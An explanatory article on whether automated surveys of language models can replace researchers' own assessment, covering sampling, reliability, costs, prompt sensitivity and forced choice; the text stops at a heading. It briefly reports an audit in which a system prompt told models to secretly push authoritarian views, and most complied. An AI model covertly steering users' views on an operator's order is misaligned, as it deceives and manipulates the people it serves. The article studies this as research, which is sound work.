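# Can automated surveys of language models replace assessment by researchers?

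## What is an automated survey of a language model, and what would a researcher do by hand?

An automated survey of a language model is a program that gives the model fixed questions, turns the replies into numbers and adds them up into scores. The questions often come from questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, on topics such as personality or attitudes to authority. Researchers use the scores to describe which values a model expresses, and to compare it with other models or with groups of people. In a manual assessment, a researcher questions the model, reads what it writes, or both, and judges which values the text expresses. A program is faster, but it is harder to settle whether it can replace the researcher, partly because "assessment" covers several kinds of work.

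The practice developed in 2022 and 2023. Johnson and colleagues gave a model the World Values Survey in 2022, and Santurkar and colleagues turned American opinion polls into a test set in 2023, according to *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Also in 2023, Perez and colleagues used language models to write and filter test questions.

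### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. A reply that reads as the model's view on police powers is therefore a string of tokens to which the model gave a high probability after the question, rather than a stored opinion that the program looked up.

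The probabilities come from training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. They then refine it in post-training, using methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. A model's answer to a question about obedience can therefore reflect both what people have written about obedience and what the developer's raters preferred, and a researcher cannot separate the two influences from the answer alone. A model is also only one component of a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Survey programs usually send their questions straight to a model through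 an API, the interface by which one piece of software uses another, and so bypass some of the components an ordinary user encounters.

One reason the same question gets different answers is how the program picks tokens. Suppose a model is asked to rate a statement from 1 to 7, and gives the token "2" a probability of 0.6, "3" a probability of 0.3 and "1" a probability of 0.1. With sampling, the program draws at random according to these probabilities and prints 2 in about six runs out of ten. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely token, so it prints 2 every time. At a temperature setting of 0 decoding is greedy, and at 1 the program samples from the probabilities unchanged. Over many sampled runs the average answer approaches 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.2. The greedy answer of 2 doesn't show that 3 had a probability of 0.3. Some survey programs read the probabilities directly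 instead of picking a token, usually as log-probabilities (the natural logarithm of 0.6 is about −0.51, and that of 0.3 is about −1.20). They then record the option with the highest value, a method that Ma and colleagues found in many studies with multiple-choice questions.

Greedy decoding should return identical text every time, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All the texts agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The differences arise because the server processes requests from many users together in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chip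 adds numbers, and because computers round their sums, a different order gives a slightly different result. Occasionally this changes which token ranks highest. The effect is probably unimportant for a survey that needs only a single digit at the start of the reply. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so small differences have more room to grow before the digit appears.

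Answers also vary with the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it replies. The model uses every token of the prompt to calculate the probabilities of possible answers, so adding an instruction or reordering the answer options can change them. Survey designers use this effect when they include a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person would.

### What psychologists mean by a good measurement

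Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so psychologists infer it from answers to many questions. Each question or statement in a questionnaire is an item. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), an audit of 17 models, quotes an item that calls for "a decent dose of law and order instead of more civil rights". A construct is the trait or value that researchers want to measure with a group of items. This item's construct is right-wing authoritarianism, which *AuAu* defines, following the psychologist Bob Altemeyer and later work, as having three parts: aggression (support for harming people when a proper authority approves of it), submission (accepting and complying with authority) and conventionalism (strong commitment to traditional norms). Despite its name, right-wing authoritarianism is not the same as support for conservative parties.

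Respondents usually answer on a Likert scale, a numbered scale of agreement. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), someone who objects mildly to the law-and-order statement would choose 3.

A measurement is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when researchers repeat it or change irrelevant details. If a model scores 2.1 on authoritarianism today, 2.1 tomorrow and 2.2 after the layout of the question changes, its score is reliable. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires scores to be stable across repeated runs and across prompts with the same meaning, and the items for one construct to agree with each other. A score can meet all these requirements and still measure the wrong thing, so *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient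 for validity.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. If a model scored as authoritarian only because it tends to agree with any statement, its score would lack construct validity. No single number can establish construct validity, so researchers have to combine evidence from the content of the survey items, how respondents arrive at their answers, how the items relate to one another, and how the score relates to other measures.

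Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts behaviour outside the test. For example, people who score high on right-wing authoritarianism tend to support harsh criminal sentences. A model's score would have predictive validity if high-scoring models also defended crackdowns more often when a user asked for a policy paper.

Questionnaires like these rely on self-report, which is what respondents say about themselves when asked directly. People tend to shade their answers to look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. A model trained on human approval could plausibly show a similar bias.

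### An automated survey step by step

In *The Ethics Engine*, Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) describe an open-source program for researchers in fields such as political psychology and education, who know the questionnaires but may not know how to program. They liken its workflow to an assembly line.

The researcher first chooses a scale, meaning a complete questionnaire with its scoring rules. The program comes with a 22-item scale for right-wing authoritarianism, a 39-item scale for left-wing authoritarianism and a 30-item questionnaire on moral values. Left-wing authoritarianism is the more contested construct; in people, it is associated with support for censorship and revolutionary violence. A settings file lists the scales, so a researcher can swap in another questionnaire without changing the rest of the code.

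The program then puts a persona prompt in front of each item. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos list six. The baseline prompt only explains the seven-point scale and asks for a number with a one-sentence justification. The neutral prompt tells the model that it has "no particular political bias". The other four tell it that it is a moderately liberal, extremely liberal, moderately conservative or extremely conservative person in the US. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos maintain that these prompts do not ask a model to predict what members of a group would say, but rely on the tendency of commercial models to adapt their replies to the views they detect in a user. Role-play is the likelier description, because the prompts assign an identity to the model and contain nothing about the user. The scores mean something similar under either explanation, since Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos also treat a score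 under a liberal persona as a measure of what the model has learned about liberals.

The survey sends each item to the model in a separate API call, without the earlier items or replies, so the answer to one item cannot affect the answer to the next. A person filling in the same questionnaire remembers earlier answers and may try to stay consistent with them. Separate calls remove this influence, and they also prevent the model from detecting contradictions between its answers.

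The program searches each reply for a valid number on the answer scale, so a rambling reply still counts. Other surveys need more complex rules. In May 2023, Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, gave 28 models about 1,400 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Their program first looked for an exact match with one of the permitted answers, then for variants seen in early tests, then for combinations of these, so that "A" and "I would choose option A" counted as the same choice.

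Two pieces of arithmetic remain. Questionnaires usually contain some items that run against the construct, so that agreement with them signals a low level of it, and the program has to turn those answers round before it adds anything up. This is reverse-coding. On a scale from 1 to 7 the rule is:

reversed answer = 8 − original answer

The score is then the average over all items.

Two invented items show how this works. Item A reads, "Citizens should obey their leaders even when they think the leaders are wrong." Item B reads, "A country is better off when people openly criticise its government." Agreeing with A is authoritarian, while agreeing with B is anti-authoritarian, so B needs reverse-coding. Suppose a model answers 2 to A and 6 to B. The program keeps the 2, turns the 6 into 8 − 6 = 2, and reports an average of 2, a low score. Without reverse-coding, the average would be 4, the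 middle of the scale, even though the model rejected authoritarianism in both answers.

| Model's replies | Answer to A | Answer to B | B after reverse-coding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects authoritarianism | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Agrees with everything | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Neutral on everything | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Reverse-coded items also protect a questionnaire against respondents who agree with whatever they read, because their scores end up in the middle of the scale instead of at the top. But a score of 4 can then come from either agreeing with every item or answering neutrally throughout, and a researcher can tell which only by checking the individual answers.

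### The run with the Neuropolitics Lab in Edinburgh

The largest application that Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos report is a study of authoritarianism, done with the Neuropolitics Lab at the University of Edinburgh. The team gave GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Grok the right-wing and left-wing scales under several persona prompts, and compared the scores with those of a human sample. The program collected over 10,000 answers, which they say took less than two hours.

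The 10,000 answers cover only 61 statements, the total across the two scales. If the team used all six prompts with all three models, one complete pass took 61 × 6 × 3 = 1,098 calls, so 10,000 answers amount to roughly nine passes. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos describe repeated runs as nearly identical, so the later passes can have added little evidence.

Under neutral prompts, all three models scored about half as high on right-wing authoritarianism as typical people. This ratio depends on how the scale is numbered, because a scale from 1 to 7 has no true zero. If people averaged 4 and the models 2, the ratio would be one half, but numbering the same answers from 0 to 6 would give averages of 3 and 1, a ratio of one third. The models scored well below people under either numbering, and a difference in points would express this better than a ratio.

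With the extreme-right persona, the models' right-wing scores were higher than Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos consider realistic for people, and their left-wing scores were too low. With the extreme-left persona, some models came near the human level of left-wing authoritarianism, though results differed considerably between the three companies' models. These scores reflect how the models portray extreme partisans, not the models' own leanings.

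They do show how far a sentence or two of instruction can move a score, and the same is true of newer models. Einwiller and colleagues gave their 17 models a system prompt that told them to secretly push authoritarian views. A system prompt is the standing instruction that a service's operator places ahead of the user's text. Agreement with authoritarian statements rose substantially in 15 of the models, fell slightly in Claude Haiku 4.5 and did not measurably change in YandexGPT 5. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because an order to promote a view is a stronger intervention than a persona, but in both the score describes a model and its prompt together.

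Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos present the Edinburgh study as validation of their tool because, they argue, the real test of research infrastructure is whether others can use it. Van Clief took part in the study, which weakens this argument a little. The study supports using automation to ask questions and extract numbers from replies when comparing models and prompts. The paper reports no comparison with a researcher's own reading of the replies, so it is unknown whether a person who read all those one-sentence justifications would have ranked the three models in the same order.

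### Asking by hand and judging by hand

Manual assessment has two parts, and a researcher can do either without the other.

A researcher working by hand types a question, reads the reply and uses it to decide what to ask next. If a model rejects blind obedience, she can ask about obedience in a war or an epidemic, point out a conflict with something it wrote earlier, or ask for a speech on the subject instead of an opinion. A program with a fixed questionnaire cannot adapt its questions in this way. Results gathered by hand are harder to compare, however, because two researchers are unlikely to ask the same things in the same order, and a second model will not receive the same conversation as the first.

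Judging by hand means reading text and deciding which values it expresses, often with a rating scale. The work is the same whether a person or a program collected the text. Ma and colleagues name eight studies in which people rated models' replies directly and six that used model-based scoring, with three studies in both groups. Model-based scoring usually uses a model judge, a language model that rates or classifies another model's text.

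A researcher can assess by hand material that a Likert scale cannot capture. One task in the audit by Einwiller and colleagues asks a model to write a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. The reply contains no number and the model has not declared any attitude, so someone has to read it and decide whether it endorses aggression, submission or conventionalism, openly or by implication, without enough critical distance. Even simpler material can be hard to judge precisely. When Einwiller and colleagues had people annotate free-text answers to questionnaire items, the exact position on the Likert scale was partly ambiguous, so they recorded only whether an answer leaned towards agreement or disagreement.

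### Three jobs: asking, scoring, interpreting

Surveying a language model involves three jobs, and automation could do some of them while a researcher does the others. Asking means putting the questions to the model and collecting its replies. Scoring means assigning a value to each reply and combining the values. Interpreting means deciding what the combined score is evidence of.

| Method | Asking | Scoring | Interpreting |
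|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics Engine | Program | The surveyed model picks a number; the program extracts and averages | Researcher |
| Free-text answers in the audit by Einwiller and colleagues | Program | Three model judges, which the researchers check against answers they annotated by hand | Researcher |
| Fully manual assessment | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher |

The middle column covers two different procedures. In the Ethics Engine, the program can score a reply in a fraction of a second because the surveyed model rates itself on the scale and the program copies down the number. Suppose a model answers 2 to the invented item A and explains that leaders deserve obedience in any emergency they declare. The program records 2, but a researcher who read the explanation might well score the reply 5. This kind of survey replaces the researcher's judgement with the model's self-report, whereas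 a survey that uses a model judge replaces it with another model's judgement. Evidence for one procedure is therefore not automatically evidence for the other.

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos do not claim to automate interpretation. They write that their tool brings out patterns, and that what the patterns mean "remains the province of researchers and society". But they also suggest that a user can stop at the score and conclude that a certain prompt with GPT-4 "looks mildly authoritarian", and that we can learn what a high score means from fifty years of research on human respondents. A user who does so is still interpreting the score, and is relying mostly on the name of the questionnaire. Applying the human research to a model is sound only if the items measure the same thing in a model as in a person, which the program does not test.

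## How much time and money does automation save?

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos write that the Ethics Engine collects over 10,000 answers from five models in under an hour, and that manual assessment on a similar scale would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars in researcher time. They say the Edinburgh run, which used three models, took under two hours. Both times are believable, since 10,000 answers in an hour is about three a second and the program queries several companies' servers in parallel. The manual figures are estimates, because nobody timed a researcher doing the same survey by hand. The paper includes no calculation to support them.

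The paper also reports that the program saved "weeks of custom programming" in the Edinburgh run, which is a different baseline from questioning a model by hand. A psychologist who cannot program might save all of those weeks, while a laboratory that already has a script for sending questions to models saves none.

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos do not report what their automated run cost, and the only price they give for automation is an illustration. Their program logs the tokens each query uses, so a team can learn in advance whether testing 1,000 items on five models will cost $50 or $500. That is 1 to 10 cents for each of 5,000 answers. At the same prices, 10,000 answers would cost $100 to $1,000.

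### Timed comparisons of people and model judges

Researchers have measured how long people and models take to score text. None of the comparisons below includes the time a researcher needs to question a model and decide what to ask next.

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with human labellers at rating four models' answers to general instructions, which included programming and mathematics. GPT-4 cost $0.06 and took about 2 seconds per query, compared with $1.30 and 257.8 seconds for a labeller. GPT-4 was therefore about 22 times cheaper and 129 times faster, but the paper still recommends using both because each kind of rater has its own biases.

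The labellers were ten students at KAIST, a South Korean university, who attended a one-hour tutorial and then worked through 60 test questions each. For every question they read a reference answer and the answers of all four models, checked the subject and skill labels that GPT-4 had attached, scored each relevant skill from 1 to 5 and rated the difficulty. They spent just over four minutes on each "query", a term Ye and colleagues do not define. It could mean one model's answer, or a whole question with its four answers, in which case each answer took about 64 seconds. Either way, the pay works out at roughly $18 an hour, less than most researchers cost.

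The gap in speed is smaller in two later comparisons, both from medicine. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, research assistants and a language model used hospital admission notes to decide whether patients had been living in a care facility. The cost given for the research assistants assumes pay of $15 to $20 an hour and leaves out employer taxes, onboarding and training. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested language models as judges of patient record summaries. Their figure for clinicians comes from an earlier study that validated the scoring form, not from a side-by-side test with the models.

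| Comparison | Text to score | Person | Model judge | Model faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Answers to general instructions | 257.8 s, $1.30 | about 2 s, $0.06 | 129 times |
| *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* | Hospital admission notes | 150 s, $0.63–0.83 | 4.2–5.8 s, $0.03 | 26–36 times |
| Croxford and colleagues | Summaries of patient records | about 600 s | 22 s, $0.05 | 27 times |

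The human times depend on how much there is to read. A clinician who checks a summary against several earlier visits needs ten minutes, but someone reading a Likert answer with a one-sentence justification would probably need well under a minute, so all three human figures are probably too high for a values survey.

The model prices in the table are also out of date. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) reports that judging 1,000 pairs costs $0.37 with Luna, $0.84 with DeepSeek and $4.11 with Gemini. A pair appears to be one text and one scoring criterion. Even Gemini, the most expensive of the three, costs less than half a cent per pair, compared with 6 cents per query for GPT-4 in 2023. However, a query in the older comparison probably covered several scores, which would make the real drop in price smaller.

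Speed varied about as much as price. On 406 pairs from HealthBench, a set of medical test questions, Gemini took 133 seconds and DeepSeek took 1,202. At those rates, 10,000 pairs would take Gemini just under an hour and DeepSeek more than eight hours. The team was running another test at the same time, which may have slowed both models. The DeepSeek bill was a third higher than the test software had estimated for the same requests, so a team that budgets from a token log should leave some margin.

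### A budget for the Edinburgh run

If a researcher judged all 10,000 answers at the pace and pay of the KAIST labellers, the work would take 10,000 × 257.8 seconds, or about 716 hours, and cost 10,000 × $1.30 = $13,000. One person working 40 hours a week would need almost 18 weeks. By this calculation, the estimates of "weeks" and "thousands of dollars" are, if anything, low.

But most of those answers are repeats, since the run had at most 1,098 distinct combinations of item, persona prompt and model. Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos conclude that extensive repeated sampling isn't necessary, and a researcher who agrees needs to judge only one answer per combination. That would take about 79 hours and cost about $1,430. Both figures would fall to a quarter if the labellers' 257.8 seconds covered four answers.

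Even this overstates the saving, because the Ethics Engine only records the number that the surveyed model picks. A researcher could do the same without using any judgement, by typing each question into a chat window and copying the answer into a spreadsheet. At an assumed 30 seconds per question, 1,098 questions would take about nine hours.

| Work by hand | Time per answer | Total time | Cost at about $18 an hour |
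|---|---|---|---|
| Judge all 10,000 answers | 257.8 s | 716 hours | $13,000 |
| Judge one answer per combination (1,098) | 257.8 s | 79 hours | $1,430 |
| The same, if 257.8 s covers four answers | 64 s | 20 hours | $360 |
| Type 10,000 questions and copy the numbers | 30 s (assumed) | 83 hours | $1,510 |
| Type 1,098 questions and copy the numbers | 30 s (assumed) | 9 hours | $170 |

For a survey that records only numbers, automation saves between one and ten days of tedious work, depending on whether the repeats are worth doing. A program also makes fewer copying errors than a tired person. But a laboratory that had to spend weeks writing its own software would lose time by automating a single pass of 1,098 questions. Automation is much more worthwhile when the software already exists and is free, as the Ethics Engine is, or when the team plans to run the survey many times.

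The smallest useful survey covers one model under the baseline prompt and produces 61 replies. A researcher could read them closely in an afternoon, even at the labellers' pace.

Other studies are too large to do by hand. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or an opinion piece, and three ways of framing the request, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. The researchers collected the replies from 30 July to 12 August, averaging about 10,600 a day. The Ethics Engine collects nearly that many in an hour, but it requests only a number and a sentence, whereas a reply in the Swedish study could run to 1,024 tokens. One person working at the labellers' pace would need about 10,600 hours, or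 roughly six working years, to read everything. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the replies instead. No team would have paid for the manual version, so it makes more sense to compare the automated study with a much smaller manual one.

### Preparation, checking and repetition

A price per answer leaves out the work that people do before and after the program runs. Some of this work takes the same amount of time whatever the size of the survey, so the time per answer falls as the survey grows. Other parts must be repeated for every new model.

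The work of preparing a survey is mostly the same however many replies researchers collect. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 proposals from three Swedish voting guides and added ten of their own, then translated the 77 writing tasks from English and edited them. With 148,302 replies, this comes to almost no work per reply, and they can reuse the material. A team that surveys a single model has to do the same preparation for a sixth of the data.

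Scoring instructions take longer to write than one might expect. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, borrow an example from earlier work: "Is there a dog in this image?" A labeller may reasonably ask whether a half-hidden dog or a wolf counts. The paper describes a three-stage remedy in which workers look for ambiguous cases, label a few as examples for the instructions, and then label the real material.

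A model judge can also need researchers to test and revise it. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a model's explanation of a persuasive image matched what the image showed. The first choice, GPT-5 with a direct prompt, agreed with the majority of three human annotators only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.145, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers analysed its errors, rewrote the guidelines, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6-astra, raising kappa to 0.418. The three annotators were co-authors. A price per judgement would not include their hours or those spent on the error analysis.

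Rewording the items adds both model calls and human work. If a team adds four new versions of each of the 61 items, the Edinburgh design grows from 1,098 calls to 5,490, which would cost between $55 and $549 at 1 to 10 cents a call. Someone must also write 244 new sentences and check that each means the same as the original. This work grows with the number of items and versions but not with the number of models, so it takes far less time per model in a survey of twenty models than in a survey of one.

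Larger surveys produce more refusals and failed replies. A program can handle most of them once somebody has written a rule, but they can be hard to notice. In the Swedish study, 1,952 replies came back blank, 1,720 of them from DeepSeek, and almost all of DeepSeek's carried a marker showing that the model had reached its length limit. The program was set to retry failed requests, but the service had reported these as successful, so the team discovered the blanks only in a later audit. A researcher typing by hand would have seen the first empty reply immediately. The classifier also labelled 1,301 replies as refusals, or 0.9% of the usable total. The rate ranged from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek, so a rule that drops refusals removes a larger share of some models' data than of others'.

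Human validation, in which people score a sample of the replies to check the program's scores, is probably the largest of the hidden costs. Bruinsma and colleagues set aside 540 replies for two people to code independently. At the labellers' pace, those 1,080 judgements would take about 77 hours and cost about $1,400. Collecting all 148,302 replies took two weeks, but the coding was still incomplete when the paper appeared on 29 September, nearly seven weeks after collection ended. The paper doesn't explain why, and the coders may have had other work.

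The cost of human ratings per reply falls with scale, because a random sample of 540 gives almost the same precision for 20,000 replies as for 148,302. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) bases a study design on the difference in price, with cheap model ratings for every answer and expensive human ratings for a subset. But Elangovan and colleagues point out that researchers measure a model judge by its agreement with human ratings, so they still need good human ratings before they can trust the model's.

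Testing a new model means repeating part of the work. The team can reuse its questions, code and scoring instructions, and the extra calls are cheap. The checks are harder to reuse, because a new model may phrase its replies differently or fail in a way that the existing rules do not catch, as DeepSeek did. Some services also change the model behind a label, and Bruinsma and colleagues say they do not assume that a model with the same label will behave the same way in future. A study that tracks a model over several years therefore needs time and money for repeated validation as well as repeated calls.

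A short formula shows how these costs combine when a model judge replaces a human reader. Let *n* be the number of answers to judge, *h* the cost of one human judgement, *a* the cost of one model judgement, *F* the cost of preparing the judge, and *v* the number of human judgements used for validation. The model judge is cheaper when

F + a × n + h × v < h × n

which means that *n* must exceed (F + h × v) ÷ (h − a).

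This estimate uses the labellers' $1.30 for *h*, the 1,080 judgements of the Swedish plan for *v*, and an assumed 40 hours of preparation at about $18 an hour, or $726, for *F*. With GPT-4 at its 2023 price of $0.06, the model judge becomes cheaper than human judges above about 1,720 answers. With a judge that costs $0.004, close to the highest of the September 2026 prices, the threshold is about 1,640. Cutting the model's price to a fifteenth lowers the threshold by less than 5% because nearly all of the cost is human work. The Edinburgh design has 1,098 distinct combinations, which is below both thresholds, so a team that wanted those replies judged once would spend less doing it by hand. If the team later surveys new models with the same judge and repeats only the validation, the threshold drops to about 1,080 answers, almost exactly the number of human judgements the validation requires.

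## Do the answers hold when the question is asked differently?

Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos gave models the same questionnaire with the same prompt ten times and got nearly identical answers. The standard deviation, roughly how far a run typically fell from the average, was often below 0.1 on a seven-point scale, even when they compared temperature 0 with temperature 1, so they consider extensive repeats unnecessary.

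Their result shows repeatability, meaning that the same prompt leads to the same answer. A reliable measurement also needs robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same despite changes that should not matter, such as rewording the instruction, reordering the answer options or changing the reply format. Suppose a model always answers 2 when asked for its "opinion" of a statement and 5 when asked for its "view". Ten runs of either wording would have a standard deviation of zero, so a researcher who used only one wording would not discover the three-point difference.

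Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos write that even slight rephrasing shifts models' answers significantly. They use a remedy from psychology, a questionnaire with many differently worded items for each construct, so that the quirks of any single item average out. But this doesn't average out the effect of the instruction, because the program puts the same one in front of every item. If the instruction raises each answer by half a point, the average also rises by half a point. The persona prompts don't serve as rewordings of the instruction, because a liberal persona is supposed to change the answer.

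The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* reports that changing the settings for generating text barely moved models' scores, while changing the phrasing of the prompt could move them significantly. The same held for a similar questionnaire called 8 Values. A team that varied only the temperature, which is one of these settings, would therefore have found steady scores and missed the effect of phrasing.

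### Ten runs or ten wordings

A short formula shows how to divide a fixed number of calls between repeats and rewordings. Let *W* be the number of wordings and *R* the number of runs of each. The standard error is the typical distance between the average that a team obtains and the average it would get from every acceptable wording:

squared standard error = (wording variance) ÷ W + (run variance) ÷ (W × R)

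A variance is a squared standard deviation. The formula treats the wordings as a random sample and the runs as independent. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding wordings shrinks both.

If a model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 between wordings and 0.1 between runs of the same wording, the average of ten runs of one wording would have a standard error of √(0.64 + 0.01/10) ≈ 0.80. Averaging one run of each of ten wordings would reduce it to √(0.64/10 + 0.01/10) ≈ 0.25.

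| Wordings | Runs of each | Calls per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 65 | 1 | 65 | 0.10 |

A researcher who saw only the ten runs of one wording would calculate an error of 0.1 ÷ √10, or about 0.03, which is 25 times too small. So Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos are right that more repeats would add little, but the calls saved should be used to test new wordings.

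The Edinburgh team could have used a different wording of the instruction in each of its roughly nine passes at no extra charge. In this example, that would have reduced the error from 0.80 to 0.27. Someone would have had to write eight more versions of the instruction, but that is much less work than rewording all 61 items.

### The order of the options

Respondents to a multiple-choice question can favour an option because of its position or its label. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) measured this in 43 models with 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey. The questions covered topics including sex, health insurance, employment and income. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the letters "A", "B" and so on as the next token, and rescaled them to add up to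 one. They then changed the order of the answers under the letters, using every order for most questions and up to 50 orders for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query.

If a model responds only to the content of the answers, each letter should receive an equal share of the probability once the researchers average over all orders. They define A-bias as the departure from that share:

A-bias = (average probability of "A") − 1 ÷ (number of options)

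Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.8 on any yes-or-no question, so its A-bias is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If a survey asks about health insurance, the model appears 80% likely to have it when "yes" is option A, and 80% likely not to have it when "no" is option A. Both results are perfectly repeatable, but the average probability of "yes" over the two orders is 50%, so the apparent answer comes entirely from the bias toward A.

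In the experiment, all the models had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled A, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction-tuned models had about as much of this bias as base models. Averaged over the different orders of the answer options, base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, regardless of model size. Instruction-tuned models departed from an even split more often.

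The choice of questions limits what we can learn about values from this result. A language model has no sex and no health insurance, so an even split may be a sensible response. An even split would be more worrying on a question about obedience or free speech, where training could have given the model a definite tendency. The bias towards a letter is harder to excuse, because it shows that an irrelevant label can produce what looks like an answer. The Ethics Engine uses numbers instead of letters, but low numbers always stand for disagreement. Reversing the numbers in half of the runs would show whether its models favour disagreement or just low numbers.

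Even typing errors that leave a question's meaning intact can change a model's answers. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, put such errors into opinion-poll questions, so that "do you think" became "do ygu think". All nine models they tested changed their answers significantly in response to edits of this kind.

### When the first token is not the answer

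Some of the instability comes from the way a program reads the answer. The census experiment used the probabilities of the first token. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared that method with reading the text that instruction-tuned models went on to write. The first token was a very poor guide to the written answer. It was also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. They warn against the method especially for sensitive topics, where models are likely to refuse.

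Refusals can distort the results when a program looks only at the probabilities of the answer letters. Suppose a model starts its reply to a question about abortion with "I" 97% of the time, usually to say "I don't have personal opinions", and with "A", "B" and "C" 2%, 0.5% and 0.5% of the time. A program that rescales the three letters to add up to 100% would report that the model chooses A with a probability of 67%, although users would see that answer only about 2% of the time.

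*Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that written answers were more robust than first-token answers when the researchers altered the questions. The two were about equally robust only for Mistral, the one model tested whose first token matched its written answer. The large option-order effects in the census study may therefore overstate the problem for a program that reads the written reply, as the Ethics Engine does. The first token is even less reliable as a guide to a reasoning model's answer, because the model writes its intermediate steps first.

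### Forced choice and what it discards

A written reply can still be hard to place on a scale. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier papers that used the Political Compass Test on language models. Ten used forced choice, meaning prompts designed to make the model pick one of the permitted answers. The test has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option.

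Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the test at temperature 0, without the extra instruction to choose. They counted a reply as valid if it picked exactly one option. They then added four increasingly forceful instructions, starting with "Only answer with the label" and ending with a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

| Models | Valid replies without forcing | Effect of forcing |
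|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or no valid replies |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None in one, 1 of 62 in the other | At least 80.6% valid |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with threats |
| Mistral 7b v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid |

None of the instructions would have given a researcher comparable scores for all these models. Dropping the invalid replies doesn't solve this. If 80.6% of a model's replies are valid, only 50 of the 62 statements can be scored, and a second model may have invalid replies to a different 12, so the two scores would cover different questions.

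Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not hold or express an opinion. But it gave arguments for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22 and refused to answer in only 6. A person who gave arguments for both sides of a tax question would be expressing a view that the four options cannot record.

A model's choice under pressure can also be misleading. The American nonprofit CivAI runs a demonstration that puts ethical and political questions to 20 models. One question describes a corrupt government that makes dissidents disappear and rigs elections, after decades of failed peaceful protest. According to The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, most models chose to overthrow the government and seize power, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to do nothing. It objected that reality would offer more possibilities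 and that it could not endorse violence, and called its choice "the failure of the question's framework rather than an actual recommendation".

A program that stored only the selected option would record passivity toward tyranny, which someone might even read as submission on a scale of authoritarianism. A researcher would see at once that the explanation supports neither reading. The Ethics Engine's one-sentence justifications could preserve such an objection, but its scores would leave it out.

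Newer models still produce many replies that do not fit a scale. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer questions from two political quizzes, while the other five chatbots were easier to push into answering. In June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 57%, while 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. A scale with a midpoint might give Gemini the middle score throughout, the same as a model that said nothing of substance on any question, and a scale without one would make Gemini look partisan.

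### Rewording the Political Compass

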